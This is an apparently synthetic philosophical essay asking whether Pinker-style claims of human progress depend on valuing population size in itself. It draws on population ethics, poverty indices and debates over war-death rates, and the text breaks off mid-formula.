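# Whether progress can be justified without assuming that more people doing more things is better

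## What progress means and what "more" could mean

Progress is change that is judged to be for the better. People apply the word to whole civilisations, single countries and particular activities such as medicine, and they usually support it with figures. *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, summarises an article published in February 2026 by the psychologist Steven Pinker and Marian Tupy, the founder of the website HumanProgress.org. According to the post, the article describes several centuries of gains in health, length of life and nutrition, along with falls in poverty and violent death. Such figures can show that something changed, but whether the change was an improvement depends on what is worth having. For some of the most common figures, it also depends on whether more people or more activity is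 good in itself.

The idea of progress became prominent in the European Enlightenment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the French writers Turgot and Condorcet thought that science and political freedom strengthen each other and together improve human life, though neither defined well-being rigorously. Hegel saw history as the gradual realisation of freedom, and Marx thought the growth of society's productive forces drove it. Kant, on one contested reading, held only that progress is possible if people reason well under good institutions. World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage discredited much of this optimism in the twentieth century, and philosophers who have returned to the subject in the last decade or so make the more modest claim that progress is local, reversible and never guaranteed. The Enlightenment writers took freedom for granted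 as the measure of a civilisation, and others later used that measure to excuse colonial rule.

### A fact and a standard

Any claim of progress involves choosing a feature by which to order earlier and later states, and then deciding which end of the ordering is better. Caruana (2002), in *Science and Progress*, separates these two steps. For example, one proposal treats evolution as progress because there are now more types of organism and a greater total mass of living matter. Caruana accepts that this ordering is clear but rejects it as a measure of progress because more living matter is not always better, citing human overpopulation as an example. Another proposal ranks organisms by their ability to gather and process information about their surroundings, which puts humans at the top, but bacteria would rank highest if the measure were the ability to make all their own components from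 inorganic compounds.

Overpopulation is a slightly loaded example, because the word implies that the extra people make things worse. The example shows that more life can be bad when it crowds or impoverishes the life already there. It doesn't settle the harder question of whether more life would be good if it did no such harm.

A complete claim of progress also has to say who or what has progressed. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer borrows the formula "x has made progress regarding y in relation to z". For example, US society has become less racist than it was 50 years ago. If x is vague, the claim becomes ambiguous when the population changes size. "Humanity is better off" may mean that the typical person lives better than before or that the world contains more good living in total, and one can be true while the other is false.

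Progress can be material or moral. Material progress is improvement in health, wealth, safety, knowledge and technical ability. Moral progress is improvement in how people treat others, or in the norms, beliefs and institutions that govern this. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whom Sauer quotes, illustrate the boundary with a change in the natural environment that happens to wipe out many infectious diseases. Everyone should welcome such a change, but Buchanan and Powell find it strange to call it moral progress when no human effort or motive played any part. Sauer prefers a wider notion that includes both kinds, partly because real improvements rarely happen without human effort. Even an American's chance of being killed by lightning has fallen thirty-seven-fold since the turn of the twentieth century, partly because of weather forecasting, safer wiring and better medicine.

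Material and moral progress are still worth distinguishing because they can move in opposite directions. In Friedrich Hayek's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it, trade brings material gains but arguably does moral harm by widening inequalities of wealth and status.

The simplest definition of moral progress is what the philosopher Dale Jamieson calls the naïve conception in *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002). On this definition, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. The first condition suits people who judge by outcomes, and the second suits people who judge by conduct. The definition doesn't require a ranking of every possible state of the world. A person who knows that A is better than B can truly say that the move from B to A was progress, even with no idea where C ranks.

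Critics usually object that the naïve conception works only if everyone shares a single principle of right action or a settled list of virtues, and modern societies share neither. Sauer replies that the definition merely states what the words mean, and that people disagree about which changes satisfy it. That seems right, but the definition then settles little, because it leaves open what counts as "better".

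In a footnote, Jamieson imagines a state B that contains everyone in state A, at the same level of happiness, plus one person who is slightly happy. Jamieson denies that this addition is enough for moral progress, writing that "we cannot simply breed our way to moral progress." The reason could be that B is no better than A, or that B is better but the gain is not a moral one, since nobody has treated anyone else better. Only someone who gives the first reason rejects the idea that more people is an improvement in itself.

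### Signs of progress and progress itself

People who cannot agree on what "better" means may still agree on what usually goes along with it. Evans (2016), in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress*, looks for a "proxy property", something that reliably accompanies moral progress without being what moral progress consists in. Similarly, philosophers who dispute whether pain simply is a brain state still agree that certain brain states accompany it and that anaesthetics work. An indicator, in this sense, is something people measure because they think it goes along with improvement, whether or not it is good in itself.

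Evans proposes a lasting rise in mean welfare as the indicator of moral progress, where welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Researchers ask people to rate their lives, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10, and can combine the answers with objective data on things like health and schooling. The evidence that mean welfare tracks moral progress is largely correlational. Happier populations have more trust and volunteering, less corruption and fewer human rights violations. These correlations leave the direction of causation uncertain, but an indicator only has to correlate with what it indicates.

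Progress and mean welfare do not always rise together. Evans notes that mean welfare would rise if a disease wiped out the frail or if someone killed all the unhappy people. Removing people who are below the mean always raises it. Conversely, racial and gender equality improved in the United States over several decades while happiness, by some measures, stayed flat. These cases don't contradict Evans, who claimed only a correlation. But someone who held that progress consists in higher mean welfare would have to call the killing progress.

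### Three ways to read the premise

Critics say that many claims of progress assume that more people doing more things is better. The difference between a good thing and a sign of a good thing also helps in examining this assumption, which has three possible meanings.

The premise that more people doing more things is better may mean that more people and more activity have final value, which is to say that they are good for their own sake, apart from their effects. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes a strict test for this kind of value, which asks whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. Anyone who accepts the premise in this sense thinks that extra people improve the world even if they do nothing for anybody else.

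The assumption that more people doing more things is better may mean that more people and more activity have instrumental value, that is, they are good for what they bring about. Sauer, for instance, argues that growth in group size is one cause of moral improvement, because growing societies come to share the benefits of cooperation with more individuals and on fairer terms. Whether that is true is a question for history and social science, and growth can also have bad effects. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, treats it as an open empirical question whether one more person now raises or lowers overall well-being.

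Or it may mean that growth is a sign of something else that is good. A population may grow because fewer children die, and shops may be busier because people have more to spend. In those cases, the children's survival or the shoppers' prosperity is good, and growth matters only as evidence of it. Growth is not always good evidence, because a population also grows when women have no say over how many children they bear.

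Only the claim about final value is the disputed premise. A person can believe that a larger population speeds up invention, or that it reflects good health, and still think that extra people do not make the world better just by existing. The three meanings are easy to confuse because the same graph of rising numbers can illustrate all of them.

The premise also combines two claims, that having more people is better and that doing more things is better, and an argument for one does not support the other. Moral philosophers have worked out a detailed case for the first. It is harder to find anyone who thinks activity is good regardless of what it achieves or what it is like for the people doing it. People who value science or art for its own sake generally value the knowledge or the painting rather than the hours spent on it.

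### The total view and the average view

The argument that more people is better comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people live and how well. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if the sum of welfare in it is greater. The value of an outcome with N people at an average welfare of Q is N × Q, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good. Adding a good life is therefore an improvement. As *Population Ethics* puts the view, having the child is good in itself, apart from any benefit to its parents or neighbours.

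The total view does not always favour more people, however. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that it needs a zero point on the scale of welfare, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. A life above zero adds to the total and a life below zero subtracts from it.

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if its welfare per person is higher, so the value of an outcome is Q, regardless of N. The total and average views rank outcomes identically when the number of people is fixed, because dividing every total by the same N doesn't change their order. When the number varies, the two views can differ enormously. The philosophers Greaves and Ord observe that the continuation and expansion of humanity is extremely important on the total view but matters relatively little on the average view.

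Many people hold neither the total view nor the average view. They have the neutrality intuition, the belief that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson's slogan for it, which Greaves quotes, is that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose that two people each have a welfare of 10 and that a third arrives with a welfare of 4, at no cost to the others. The world is then better on the total view, because the total rises from 20 to 24, worse on the average view, because the average falls from 10 to 8, and neither better nor worse according to the neutrality intuition.

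Each position has a problem. The total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, an implication philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. More strangely, the average view implies that if a world's only inhabitant is in agony, adding a million people in very slightly milder agony would improve that world. Defenders of the neutrality intuition have to explain why adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse when adding a miserable one plainly makes it worse.

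### Copying a society

Economists faced the same problem in measuring poverty. Their standard indices satisfy the population principle: copying the whole population exactly leaves the measure unchanged. Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2002), in *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement*, explain the principle with two identical societies that merge. The merged society has twice as many poor people and twice as many people overall, so the index stays the same. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, presents an alternative, replication scaling, under which the measure grows in proportion to the population when it is copied.

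The operation also works for welfare. If we copy a society of two people with a welfare of 10 each, four people now live exactly as the two did. An example with murder needs a larger society, such as a town of 100,000 people with five murders a year, which we can copy in the same way.

| Measure | Before copying | After copying | Satisfies the population principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 20 | 40 | No |
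| Average welfare | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Murders a year | 5 | 10 | No |
| Murders a year per 100,000 people | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The total doubles because each individual contributes to it independently of the rest, so a copy contributes as much as the original. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) calls this kind of view additive. Nobody's life has changed, so any disagreement about whether the copied society is better concerns only the number of people. The table also shows how a careless choice of measures can make the larger society look better. Someone who reports total welfare alongside the murder rate counts the extra people's welfare but leaves out the extra murders.

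Per-person measures also rest on a decision about numbers: that extra people who live just as the others do make no difference for good or ill. Hassoun and Subramanian (2012), in *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons*, prove that this population principle conflicts with other plausible rules. Two such rules are enough to show the conflict: adding a person who is not poor should leave poverty unchanged, and adding another equally poor person should raise it. Copying a population of one poor person and one rich person gives two of each, and under the population principle poverty stays the same. Removing one of the rich people also leaves it the same, by the first rule. But the result is the original pair plus one more poor person, so by the second rule poverty should have risen. Chakravarty and colleagues remark that people who run soup kitchens tend to count the number of poor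 people for much this reason.

### Two questions for any measure

We can test whether calling a rise in some measure progress depends on valuing numbers in themselves by supposing that the population is copied exactly. Exact copying removes every effect of numbers, because the copies bring the originals no crowding and no new ideas, and everyone's health and income stay the same. If the measure still rises, anyone who calls that rise progress must hold that more people living equally good lives is better in itself. Real populations never grow by exact copying, so a defender of the measure can still appeal to the effects of growth or to what growth is a sign of, but must specify these and give evidence for them.

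A measure such as recorded income can rise when activity grows but nobody's life improves. If two households that have always cooked their own dinners begin to cook for each other for pay, recorded income goes up, but both eat as they did before. Evans considers a related objection, that making a rich society richer is no moral gain. Evans replies that research on whether more wealth brings more happiness is mixed, and that where wealth does help, the benefit arguably comes from how people spend it, for example on shared experiences or on other people. On this view, wealth is a means or an indicator and has no value of its own.

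A measure can rise in one of these cases and not in the other. Total welfare rises when the society doubles but not when the households swap dinners, while income per person does the reverse. A view is not refuted just because its measure rises when the society is copied. Someone who holds the total view can accept that total welfare doubles and welcome it, but a person with the neutrality intuition will not be persuaded without an argument for the total view itself. A measure that does not change under copying may still be a poor one. Mean welfare, for example, can rise because unhappy people have died.

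## Pinker's list of things that have improved

Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is probably the best-known recent argument that the world has progressed. Pinker charts dozens of trends in health, wealth, safety, freedom and knowledge, and credits the gains to the ideals of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment, chiefly reason, science and humanism. He uses "humanism" to mean putting the well-being of individuals ahead of the glory of a tribe, nation or religion.

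The argument that these trends amount to progress takes up only a few lines in an excerpt from the book on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Most people agree that life is better than death, health than sickness, food than hunger, safety than danger, freedom than tyranny and knowledge than ignorance.
2. Researchers can measure all of these things.
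3. The things that people prefer have increased over time.
4. Therefore, there has been progress.

The complete list has thirteen pairs, including equal rights over bigotry, happiness over misery, and time for family, friends, culture and nature over drudgery. Pinker had already used seven of them as "yardsticks" in *Human Progress Quantified* (2015). In a 2018 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the question of whether progress has occurred "a testable hypothesis". Data can test the trends, but not the judgment that health is better than sickness.

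Pinker also infers what is better from what most people prefer, and most people can be wrong. He could add a premise that whatever nearly everyone prefers is good. It is safer to read his argument as addressed to people who already share those preferences. Its conclusion is then that the world has improved by their own standards. Few readers would want to give up those standards, because few would prefer to die young.

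None of the thirteen pairs implies that more people or more activity is better. "Life is better than death" compares two fates of someone who already exists, so a person can want every child to survive without thinking the parents should have had another. Anyone who prefers leisure to drudgery thinks some activity is worth reducing.

### The main trends

Many of the most recent figures come from *The Golden Age of Humanity?* (Pinker and Tupy, 2025), an essay first published in the online magazine The Free Press on 24 November 2025. The February 2026 post on Why Evolution Is True responds to it. The figures below for literacy and working hours come from Pinker's 2018 talk, which *Steven Pinker Asks "Is the World Getting Better or Worse?"* (Clemens, 2018) reproduces in part.

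| Measure | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in Europe | 33 years in 1800 | 79 years |
| European children who die before the age of five | A third to a half before 1900 | 0.3 per cent |
| Share of humanity in extreme poverty | 90 per cent around 1800 | Under 9 per cent |
| Homicides a year per 100,000 people in Europe | About 40 in the fourteenth century | About 1 |
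| People who can read and write | At most 15 per cent of Europeans before the seventeenth century | Over 90 per cent of people under 25 worldwide |
| Weekly working hours in Western countries | Over 60 in the nineteenth century | Under 40 |

The many children who died pulled the average life expectancy down to 33, so the figure did not mean that adults usually died at that age. Much of the later gain came from saving children. That improvement has continued outside Europe. In March 2026 the newsletter of Human Progress, Tupy's website, reported that child mortality had fallen by 60 per cent since 1990.

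### Rates and totals

Every figure in the table is a share, a rate or an average, so adding an exact copy of the whole population would leave them all unchanged. Pinker prefers such measures. In Positive News's extract from the book, he measures violence by the share of living people who suffer it. Someone can therefore call these trends progress without thinking that a larger population is better in itself.

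Extra activity doesn't by itself improve the measures on Pinker's list. If two households start cooking each other's dinners for pay, neither household lives longer or becomes more literate. Their recorded working hours rise, which Pinker counts as a change for the worse.

World output, which the book also charts, differs because it is a total. It doubles if the population is copied, and it rises if people start paying each other to cook their dinners. Pinker's argument doesn't need it, because he can use output per person, which copying the population doesn't change. The book defends national income per person mainly as an indicator, arguing that it correlates with longer life, better health, peace and human rights.

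Pinker also uses totals in other writing. *Enlightenment Wars*, his January 2019 reply to critics, mentions that a billion people escaped extreme poverty in 25 years and that a record number of people live in democracies. A larger population makes both numbers easier to reach, but it makes a low total of something bad harder to reach. Deaths from natural disasters reached a record low in 2018 even though the population was larger than ever, so the total understates the improvement.

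Critics also use totals. In *The PowerPoint Philosophe*, published in The Nation, the historian David A. Bell objects that the number of refugees is approaching levels not seen since the Second World War. But the world's population has more than tripled since then, so an equal number of refugees would now be a much smaller share of humanity, though the total still matters to those who have to house them.

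Pinker believes that more people can be better. The book's chapter on wealth describes each additional healthy, well-fed person as capable of happiness, and adds that "the world is a better place for having more of them". Someone who holds the total view would say the same. Yet in *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker calls population growth the main source of pressure on the environment and treats its slowdown since 1962 as good news. The two remarks are consistent, because extra good lives might be valuable in themselves and still do harm through crowding or pollution. But a reader who rejects the first remark can still count every trend in the table as progress.

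### When would you choose to live?

Pinker also offers a question, taken from Barack Obama, that combines the separate trends into a single judgement: "When would you choose to live if you didn't know who you would be?" In his *Howard University Commencement Address* (2016), Obama says that someone choosing when to be born, without knowing their nationality, sex, race, wealth, sexuality or religion, should choose now. In *Pinker and Tupy vs. Kingsnorth* (2025), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne compares this kind of choice to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to judge social arrangements as if they did not know their own place in society.

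The test closely resembles the average view. Suppose N people live at a certain time, with welfare levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and you have an equal chance of being any of them. Your expected welfare is (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / N, which is the average, Q. Population size makes no difference. You would rather be born among one billion people at level 7 than among 20 billion at level 6, although total welfare is 7 billion in the smaller population and 120 billion in the larger one.

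The result depends on the assumption that you will certainly exist. Suppose instead that only some of 40 billion possible people will ever live, and that never existing counts as zero. Your chance of being one of the billion is 1/40, so your expected welfare is 7/40, or 0.175. Your chance of being one of the 20 billion is 1/2, so your expected welfare is 3. In general, your expected welfare is now N × Q divided by the fixed number of possible people, so you would choose as someone with the total view would. Obama and Pinker both ask the question on the assumption that you are sure to be born, so they compare only the prospects of people who exist.

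A reader's comment below Why Evolution Is True's post changes the lottery in another way. The reader points out that someone drawn at random from everyone who lived between the years 1000 and 2025 would very probably have lived after 1750, and takes the fact that "there is so much more human life" as evidence that life is better. But the draw only shows when most people lived, and the result would be the same whether they were happy or miserable. To get from the number of lives to an improvement, the reader has to assume that more life is good in itself or that it is a sign of better living.

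The test doesn't match the average view exactly. A cautious person might avoid a period with a high average if a few people in it had terrible lives. The test also handles the killing of unhappy people better. Killing them raises the average, but someone who might be born into such a society would have to consider the risk of being killed.

Pinker is not quite right to treat the test as equivalent to asking whether most of humanity is better off than before. Suppose ten people start at a well-being level of 5, then six rise to 6 and four fall to 2. Most are better off, but the average has dropped from 5 to 4.4, and someone who didn't know which of the ten they would be would prefer the earlier state. This hardly matters for the historical record, since the long-run gains in lifespan and schooling have reached most people and raised the averages too.

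"Now" may no longer be the right answer. The economist Angus Deaton's *The Great Escape* (2013) described 250 years of rising health and living standards and claimed that life was better than ever. Deaton (2023) later wrote that this may have been true in 2013 but probably no longer was, even for the typical person. If so, someone taking the test should choose a year around 2013, though Pinker and Tupy's claim that the twenty-first century is a better time to live than any before it could still be true.

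### Objections about the facts

Some critics suspected that Pinker had selected charts to suit the conclusion. Pinker replies that the book begins with long life, prosperity and education, which every thinker on social progress accepts as basic. Pinker took the data from universities, governments and international bodies, avoiding campaign groups, and showed each dataset from its first year to its last. The environment is a partial exception because no long-run global measure of its quality exists. Pinker instead chose four charts with good trends and one with an alarming trend, for carbon dioxide emissions, and concedes that perhaps the book should also have included biodiversity and fresh water.

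Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, ran a check that depends much less on Pinker's selection. In *Has life gotten better?: the post-industrial era*, he first lists what seems to matter for quality of life, then goes through all the charts on Our World in Data. Over the last two centuries, poverty, hunger, physical health and education improved impressively. Mental health looks mostly flat, and deaths from substance use have risen since 1990. Karnofsky could find no good series on job satisfaction or on whether people find their lives meaningful.

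In Karnofsky's figures, suicide is mostly unchanged since 1950, whereas Pinker reports a 38 per cent fall worldwide since 1994. Both may be right, because they start from different years. Pinker himself criticises writers who describe a suicide epidemic in the United States for starting in 1999, when the American rate was close to its lowest.

The choice of starting year also affects the book as a whole. The historian Ada Palmer finds most of its data convincing, but remarks in Harvard Magazine's *Can Science Justify Itself?* that a chart of falling war deaths that begins in 1945 might look very different if it began in 1600. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky counted 73 figures in the part of the book arguing that the world has improved. Only six begin before 1700, and only one, for world output, begins before 1300. Karnofsky doesn't mean this as a criticism, because the book is about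 the period since the Enlightenment. But he notes that income per person grew only slightly before 1700, so most of the earlier growth in the book's longest series must have come from population.

To look further back, Karnofsky charted the average quality of human life over 300,000 years. The chart is a subjective guess based mostly on the logarithm of average world income, so each doubling of income counts equally. For the period before agriculture, Karnofsky assumed that three-quarters of people lived in nomadic, egalitarian groups, and treated this advantage as equivalent to a fourfold increase in income. On the chart, life gets worse when farming begins, shows no clear trend until the Industrial Revolution, and then improves quickly to its highest level today. Karnofsky made sure that the adjustment kept early foragers well below people today, so the chart illustrates the belief that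 people now live better than foragers did but isn't evidence for it.

The horizontal axis of the chart counts everyone who ever lived, in order of birth, instead of years. A century with more births is therefore wider, but it is higher only if people lived better. If height measured welfare from a true zero, someone with the average view would compare the heights of two periods, and someone with the total view would compare their areas.

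Karnofsky concludes that "life has gotten better" describes a few hundred years and doesn't show that science and technology always improve life. The chart leaves out animals, for whom factory farming may well have reversed the trend.

Bell also objects, more narrowly, that real wages in the United States had stagnated for several decades, and that Pinker's source on democracy gave Hungary and Poland perfect scores and rated Russia as more democratic than not. These criticisms weaken Pinker's claims about wages and freedom but not his claim that child deaths have fallen.

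### Objections about the values

Pinker admits that not everyone would accept his exact list. Its values are humanistic and leave out salvation, heroism, honour, glory and authenticity. Palmer replies that many religions can and do prefer life to death, health to sickness and knowledge to superstition. That seems right for each pair taken alone, though freedom and equal rights have always been more controversial than health. Disagreements get harder when something on the list conflicts with something missing from it. A crusader can agree that peace is better than war and still think that salvation is worth a war. Many people can agree on the list partly because it doesn't rank its items against each other or against anything else.

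Critics have also called it callous to answer human suffering with statistics. Pinker replies that counting treats every life as equally precious, while vivid stories favour victims who are nearby or photogenic. This is a good defence of statistics, but it doesn't settle whether extra lives are an improvement, because a total and an average both give every person equal weight.

Jacobin's *Pinker's Progress* (2025) accepts that the progress is real but objects to the growing gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be. It compares the present with what is possible, whereas Pinker compares it with the past. For example, if a society's ability to prevent disease grows faster than its use of that ability, people become healthier while avoidable illness also increases. Pinker's claim of progress is therefore compatible with a growing gap, and critics who accept his claim can still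 blame those who could have done more.

Another objection is that material gains leave people without meaning. Pinker raised the worry himself when the book came out, asking whether Enlightenment ideals were "too tepid to engage our animal spirits" (quoted in the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Faith and Enlightenment in Dark Times*). Pinker and Tupy wrote their essay partly in answer to the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who argues that the West lost its shared purpose when it gave up Christianity. They reply that nobody knows how meaningful medieval peasants found their lives, because the peasants left no records, and that people in the richest and freest countries now report the greatest satisfaction. They also point out that 232 million of the world's 281 million migrants in 2020 had moved to high-income countries. This is weak evidence about meaning, because people also move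 for wages and safety.

Noah Carl and Bo Winegard, editors of the magazine Aporia, make a more careful version of the objection in *Is progress always good?* (2024). They were responding to a podcast in which a presenter asked Pinker whether people need some kind of struggle. Pinker answered that people can find plenty of meaning in making others healthier and safer, and that a little alienation is better than a holy war in which millions die. Carl and Winegard agree that talk of a crisis of meaning today is overblown. But they deny that economic growth and new technology will raise well-being forever, and think such a crisis could come fairly soon.

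In *Steven Pinker replies to our article on progress and meaning*, Pinker says that Carl and Winegard misdescribed his book. He says he never predicted a world without hardship, and he thinks such a world is impossible because every solution creates new problems. Carl and Winegard respond on the same page by restating their argument that people find meaning in being useful to those around them, and that future technologies may take over so much that many people no longer feel useful. Pinker's reply doesn't quite answer this, because people could feel useless in a world full of problems if machines solved them. But Carl and Winegard are making a prediction, which doesn't count against the progress of the last two centuries.

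Their argument gives activity a value that Pinker's list mostly leaves out, but that value lies in what being useful does for the person. Meaning could therefore become a fourteenth item on the list, measured person by person like happiness. It would not follow that a society improves whenever more people do more things.

### Whether well-being makes morality objective

In their essay, Pinker and Tupy also try to justify the values on the list. They first claim that everyone demands some basic well-being for themselves, since people who were not alive, fed, educated and part of a community could not reason about morality. But people in a community can help or hurt each other, and none of them can seriously say "I may hurt you, but you may not hurt me, because I'm me." So anyone who demands these conditions has to grant them to others too. On this account, morality follows from the combination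 of self-interest, living among others, and impartiality.

Coyne accepts all the data on progress but rejects this argument. According to Why Evolution Is True, judging acts by their effect on well-being is a preference, even if most people share it. Followers of Kant, who judge acts by rules, do not. Defining the moral act as the one that increases well-being assumes what the definition was meant to prove. Coyne also argues that there is no common scale for comparing different kinds of well-being, for example when the interests of a pregnant woman and a fetus conflict.

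The argument from consistency works against people who demand exceptions for themselves, but it doesn't show that well-being is the only thing worth demanding. An inquisitor who wanted salvation for everyone, and who would have accepted the same treatment if found to be a heretic, would be just as impartial. Pinker and Tupy would reply that there is no hell to save anyone from. That may well be true, but then the inquisitor's mistake is factual, and impartiality alone could not have exposed it.

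The lack of a common measure for these goods is a limited problem for the claim of progress, because people have to weigh goods against each other only when some rise and others fall. If health, safety, education and income have all improved, the overall change is an improvement whatever weight each one gets. The claim doesn't need an objective morality either. Coyne calls morality a preference and still considers human progress beyond doubt. Without an objective foundation, however, Pinker cannot tell people who reject the list that they are mistaken about what is good.

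Even if Pinker and Tupy's argument succeeded, it would not support the idea that having more people is better. It gives people who live together and make demands on each other a reason to treat each other well. Someone who is never born makes no demands and has no community, so the argument gives the living no reason to create more people.

### Objections about the causes

Pinker credits the gains to Enlightenment ideals. Bell grants that human life has improved enormously in many respects but disputes this explanation. He complains that Pinker's book almost completely ignores the social movements that fought for equal rights, better working conditions and the end of slavery. Devout Christians, above all Quakers, were among the first to organise against slavery. Bell adds that the Enlightenment was not a single project, and that Rousseau, its most popular author, fiercely criticised most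 forms of progress.

Palmer gives a similar example from the history of science. In the early seventeenth century, Francis Bacon urged people to invest in scientific research long before it had produced many practical benefits. He had no evidence that it would do so and appealed to religion instead, arguing that a good God would not have given humans desires without the means to satisfy them. Religious belief thus helped to start one of the activities that Pinker credits with human progress.

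Pinker answers that the book defends a set of ideals and that "Enlightenment" was the best label for them. Some eighteenth-century thinkers were religious or racist, but Pinker denies that this counts against the ideals. This deals with the complaint about Rousseau but makes the causal claim harder to test. If the label covers any use of reason to improve human lives, it also covers much of what the Quaker campaigners did, and almost any successful reform will seem to confirm the theory. The order of events does not establish the causal claim either, since the growth of trade and states and the campaigns of organised workers also came before many of the gains.

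Pinker needs his account of what caused progress to advise people on how to get more of it, but the judgement that progress has occurred does not depend on that account. Fewer children die than in 1800, which is an improvement whether secular philosophers, devout reformers or sewer builders deserve the credit.

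## War deaths and extreme poverty counted as shares and as numbers

The Second World War killed more people than any other war, but several earlier atrocities may have killed a larger share of the world's population. Pinker relied on shares in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to argue that violence has declined over thousands of years. Governments and economists also have to choose between shares and numbers when they measure poverty, because the share of people who are poor can fall while the number rises.

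### Scaling the dead

To compare atrocities from different centuries, Pinker converts each death toll into a mid-twentieth-century equivalent:

scaled toll = estimated deaths × (world population in the mid-twentieth century ÷ world population at the time)

The An Lushan revolt, a rebellion against China's Tang dynasty from 755 to 763, ranks worst when death tolls are scaled to world population. Pinker gives a toll of 36 million, about a sixth of everyone then alive. The mid-twentieth-century world had about twelve times as many people, so the scaled toll is 429 million. The figures below are from *Taken from Steven Pinker’s*, a reader's online transcription of the book's list of 21 atrocities.

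| Event | Estimated deaths | Scaled deaths | Rank by number | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 55 million | 55 million | 1 | 9 |
| Mongol conquests | 40 million | 278 million | 3 | 2 |
| An Lushan revolt | 36 million | 429 million | 4 | 1 |
| Mideast slave trade | 19 million | 132 million | 9 | 3 |
| First World War | 15 million | 15 million | 13 | 16 |

The An Lushan figure is very doubtful. It is the number of people missing from the Chinese census after the revolt, and many of them may still have been alive. Jones (2022) reports in *The darker angels of our nature* that historians think much of the drop occurred because officials counted less efficiently and left out occupations that the state no longer taxed. Matthew White, who compiled Pinker's figures, later cut the estimate to 13 million. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail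 risk of violent conflicts*, give a range of 8 to 36 million and add that even 13 million could be ten times too high.

If the revolt killed 13 million people, its scaled toll is about 155 million and it drops to second place. If it killed 8 million, it drops to sixth. It stays above the Second World War as long as it killed more than about 4.6 million. Pinker's claim that the Second World War was not the worst atrocity by share therefore holds even if there is a large error in this one figure, though other early tolls are uncertain too.

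### Pinker's reasons for using rates

In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker gives several reasons for dividing the number of victims by population. One is that a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots. If the number of victims stays the same while the population grows, something must have changed to let the extra people grow up safely.

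Another argument is that counting only victims leads to absurd conclusions. Halving a population without changing its murder rate would be better than cutting the rate by a third, because it would prevent more murders. A society with a constant rate of violence would get worse simply by growing, and every birth would be an evil because the child might become a victim. These examples refute the view that only the number of victims matters, but not the view that the number is one of the things that matter.

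Pinker's remaining argument in the book has two versions. In the first, the number of people who enjoy full lives "has to be counted as a moral good" and weighed against the harm to victims. This version assumes that additional good lives make the world better, and it doesn't support using rates. Suppose a full life counts as +1 and a violent death as −5. A society of 100 people with 10 violent deaths scores 90 − 50 = 40. A society of 1,000 people with 110 violent deaths scores 890 − 550 = 340. The larger society scores higher even though its members run a greater risk of violent death, 11 per cent instead of 10.

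The second version resembles Obama's question about when to be born. Pinker asks how likely you would be to become a victim if you were one of the people alive in a given era, and that likelihood equals the rate. He could drop the first version without weakening his argument.

### When a lower rate helps nobody

A rate can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose the town in the earlier example, with 100,000 people and five murders a year, gains a new district where another 100,000 people are born and nobody commits murder. Five people in the old district are still murdered each year, but the town's murder rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000. The original residents have gained nothing, so to call the change an improvement, you have to give weight to the safe lives of the people who were added.

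Exact copying doesn't expose this problem. A measure can satisfy the population principle and still improve only because safe people have joined the population.

The number of victims has the opposite fault, because it doesn't adjust for how many people were exposed to the risk. If the new district had three murders a year, the total would rise from five to eight, although nobody in the old district would be in more danger and the new residents would be safer than their neighbours.

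A rate is the right measure for someone deciding where to live, or checking whether the police protect people better than they used to. To measure how much harm people have suffered, or to plan hospital beds or refugee camps, we need the total number of victims. If that number falls while the population grows, population growth cannot fully explain the lower rate.

Cirillo and Taleb quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asks "why should we be content with only a relative decrease?" Epstein suggests that Pinker might be satisfied with two million war deaths a year in a world of nine billion. But that would be 22 deaths per 100,000 people, about seven times the 2025 rate, so Pinker would have to call it a disaster. Epstein's objection is stronger when the rate stays constant. If the 2025 rate continued until the population reached nine billion, roughly 24,000 more people would die in war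 each year than in 2025, and the larger population would not make their deaths any less bad for them.

### Safety in large groups

Pinker also uses rates to compare states with bands and tribes, and finds that people in states have been much less likely to die in war. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) argue that this comparison confuses being violent with being vulnerable. They compared annual war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, and the countries that fought in the two world wars. According to the Scientific American article *Steven Pinker*, larger societies lost a smaller percentage of their members but more people in total. Falk attributes this to small groups being easier to devastate, much as a person is more vulnerable alone in a dark alley than in a football crowd.

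Falk and Hildebolt, quoted in Godfrey's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019), compare Pinker's reasoning to calling squirrel monkeys cleverer than humans because their brains are larger relative to their bodies. Pinker replied that their study was "mindless curve-fitting". The Soviet Union lost more people than India in the Second World War because Hitler invaded it, and population size had little to do with it.

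Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, tested the effect of size with more data. They modelled the number of people a society commits to fighting, W, as a power of its population, P:

W = K × P^X

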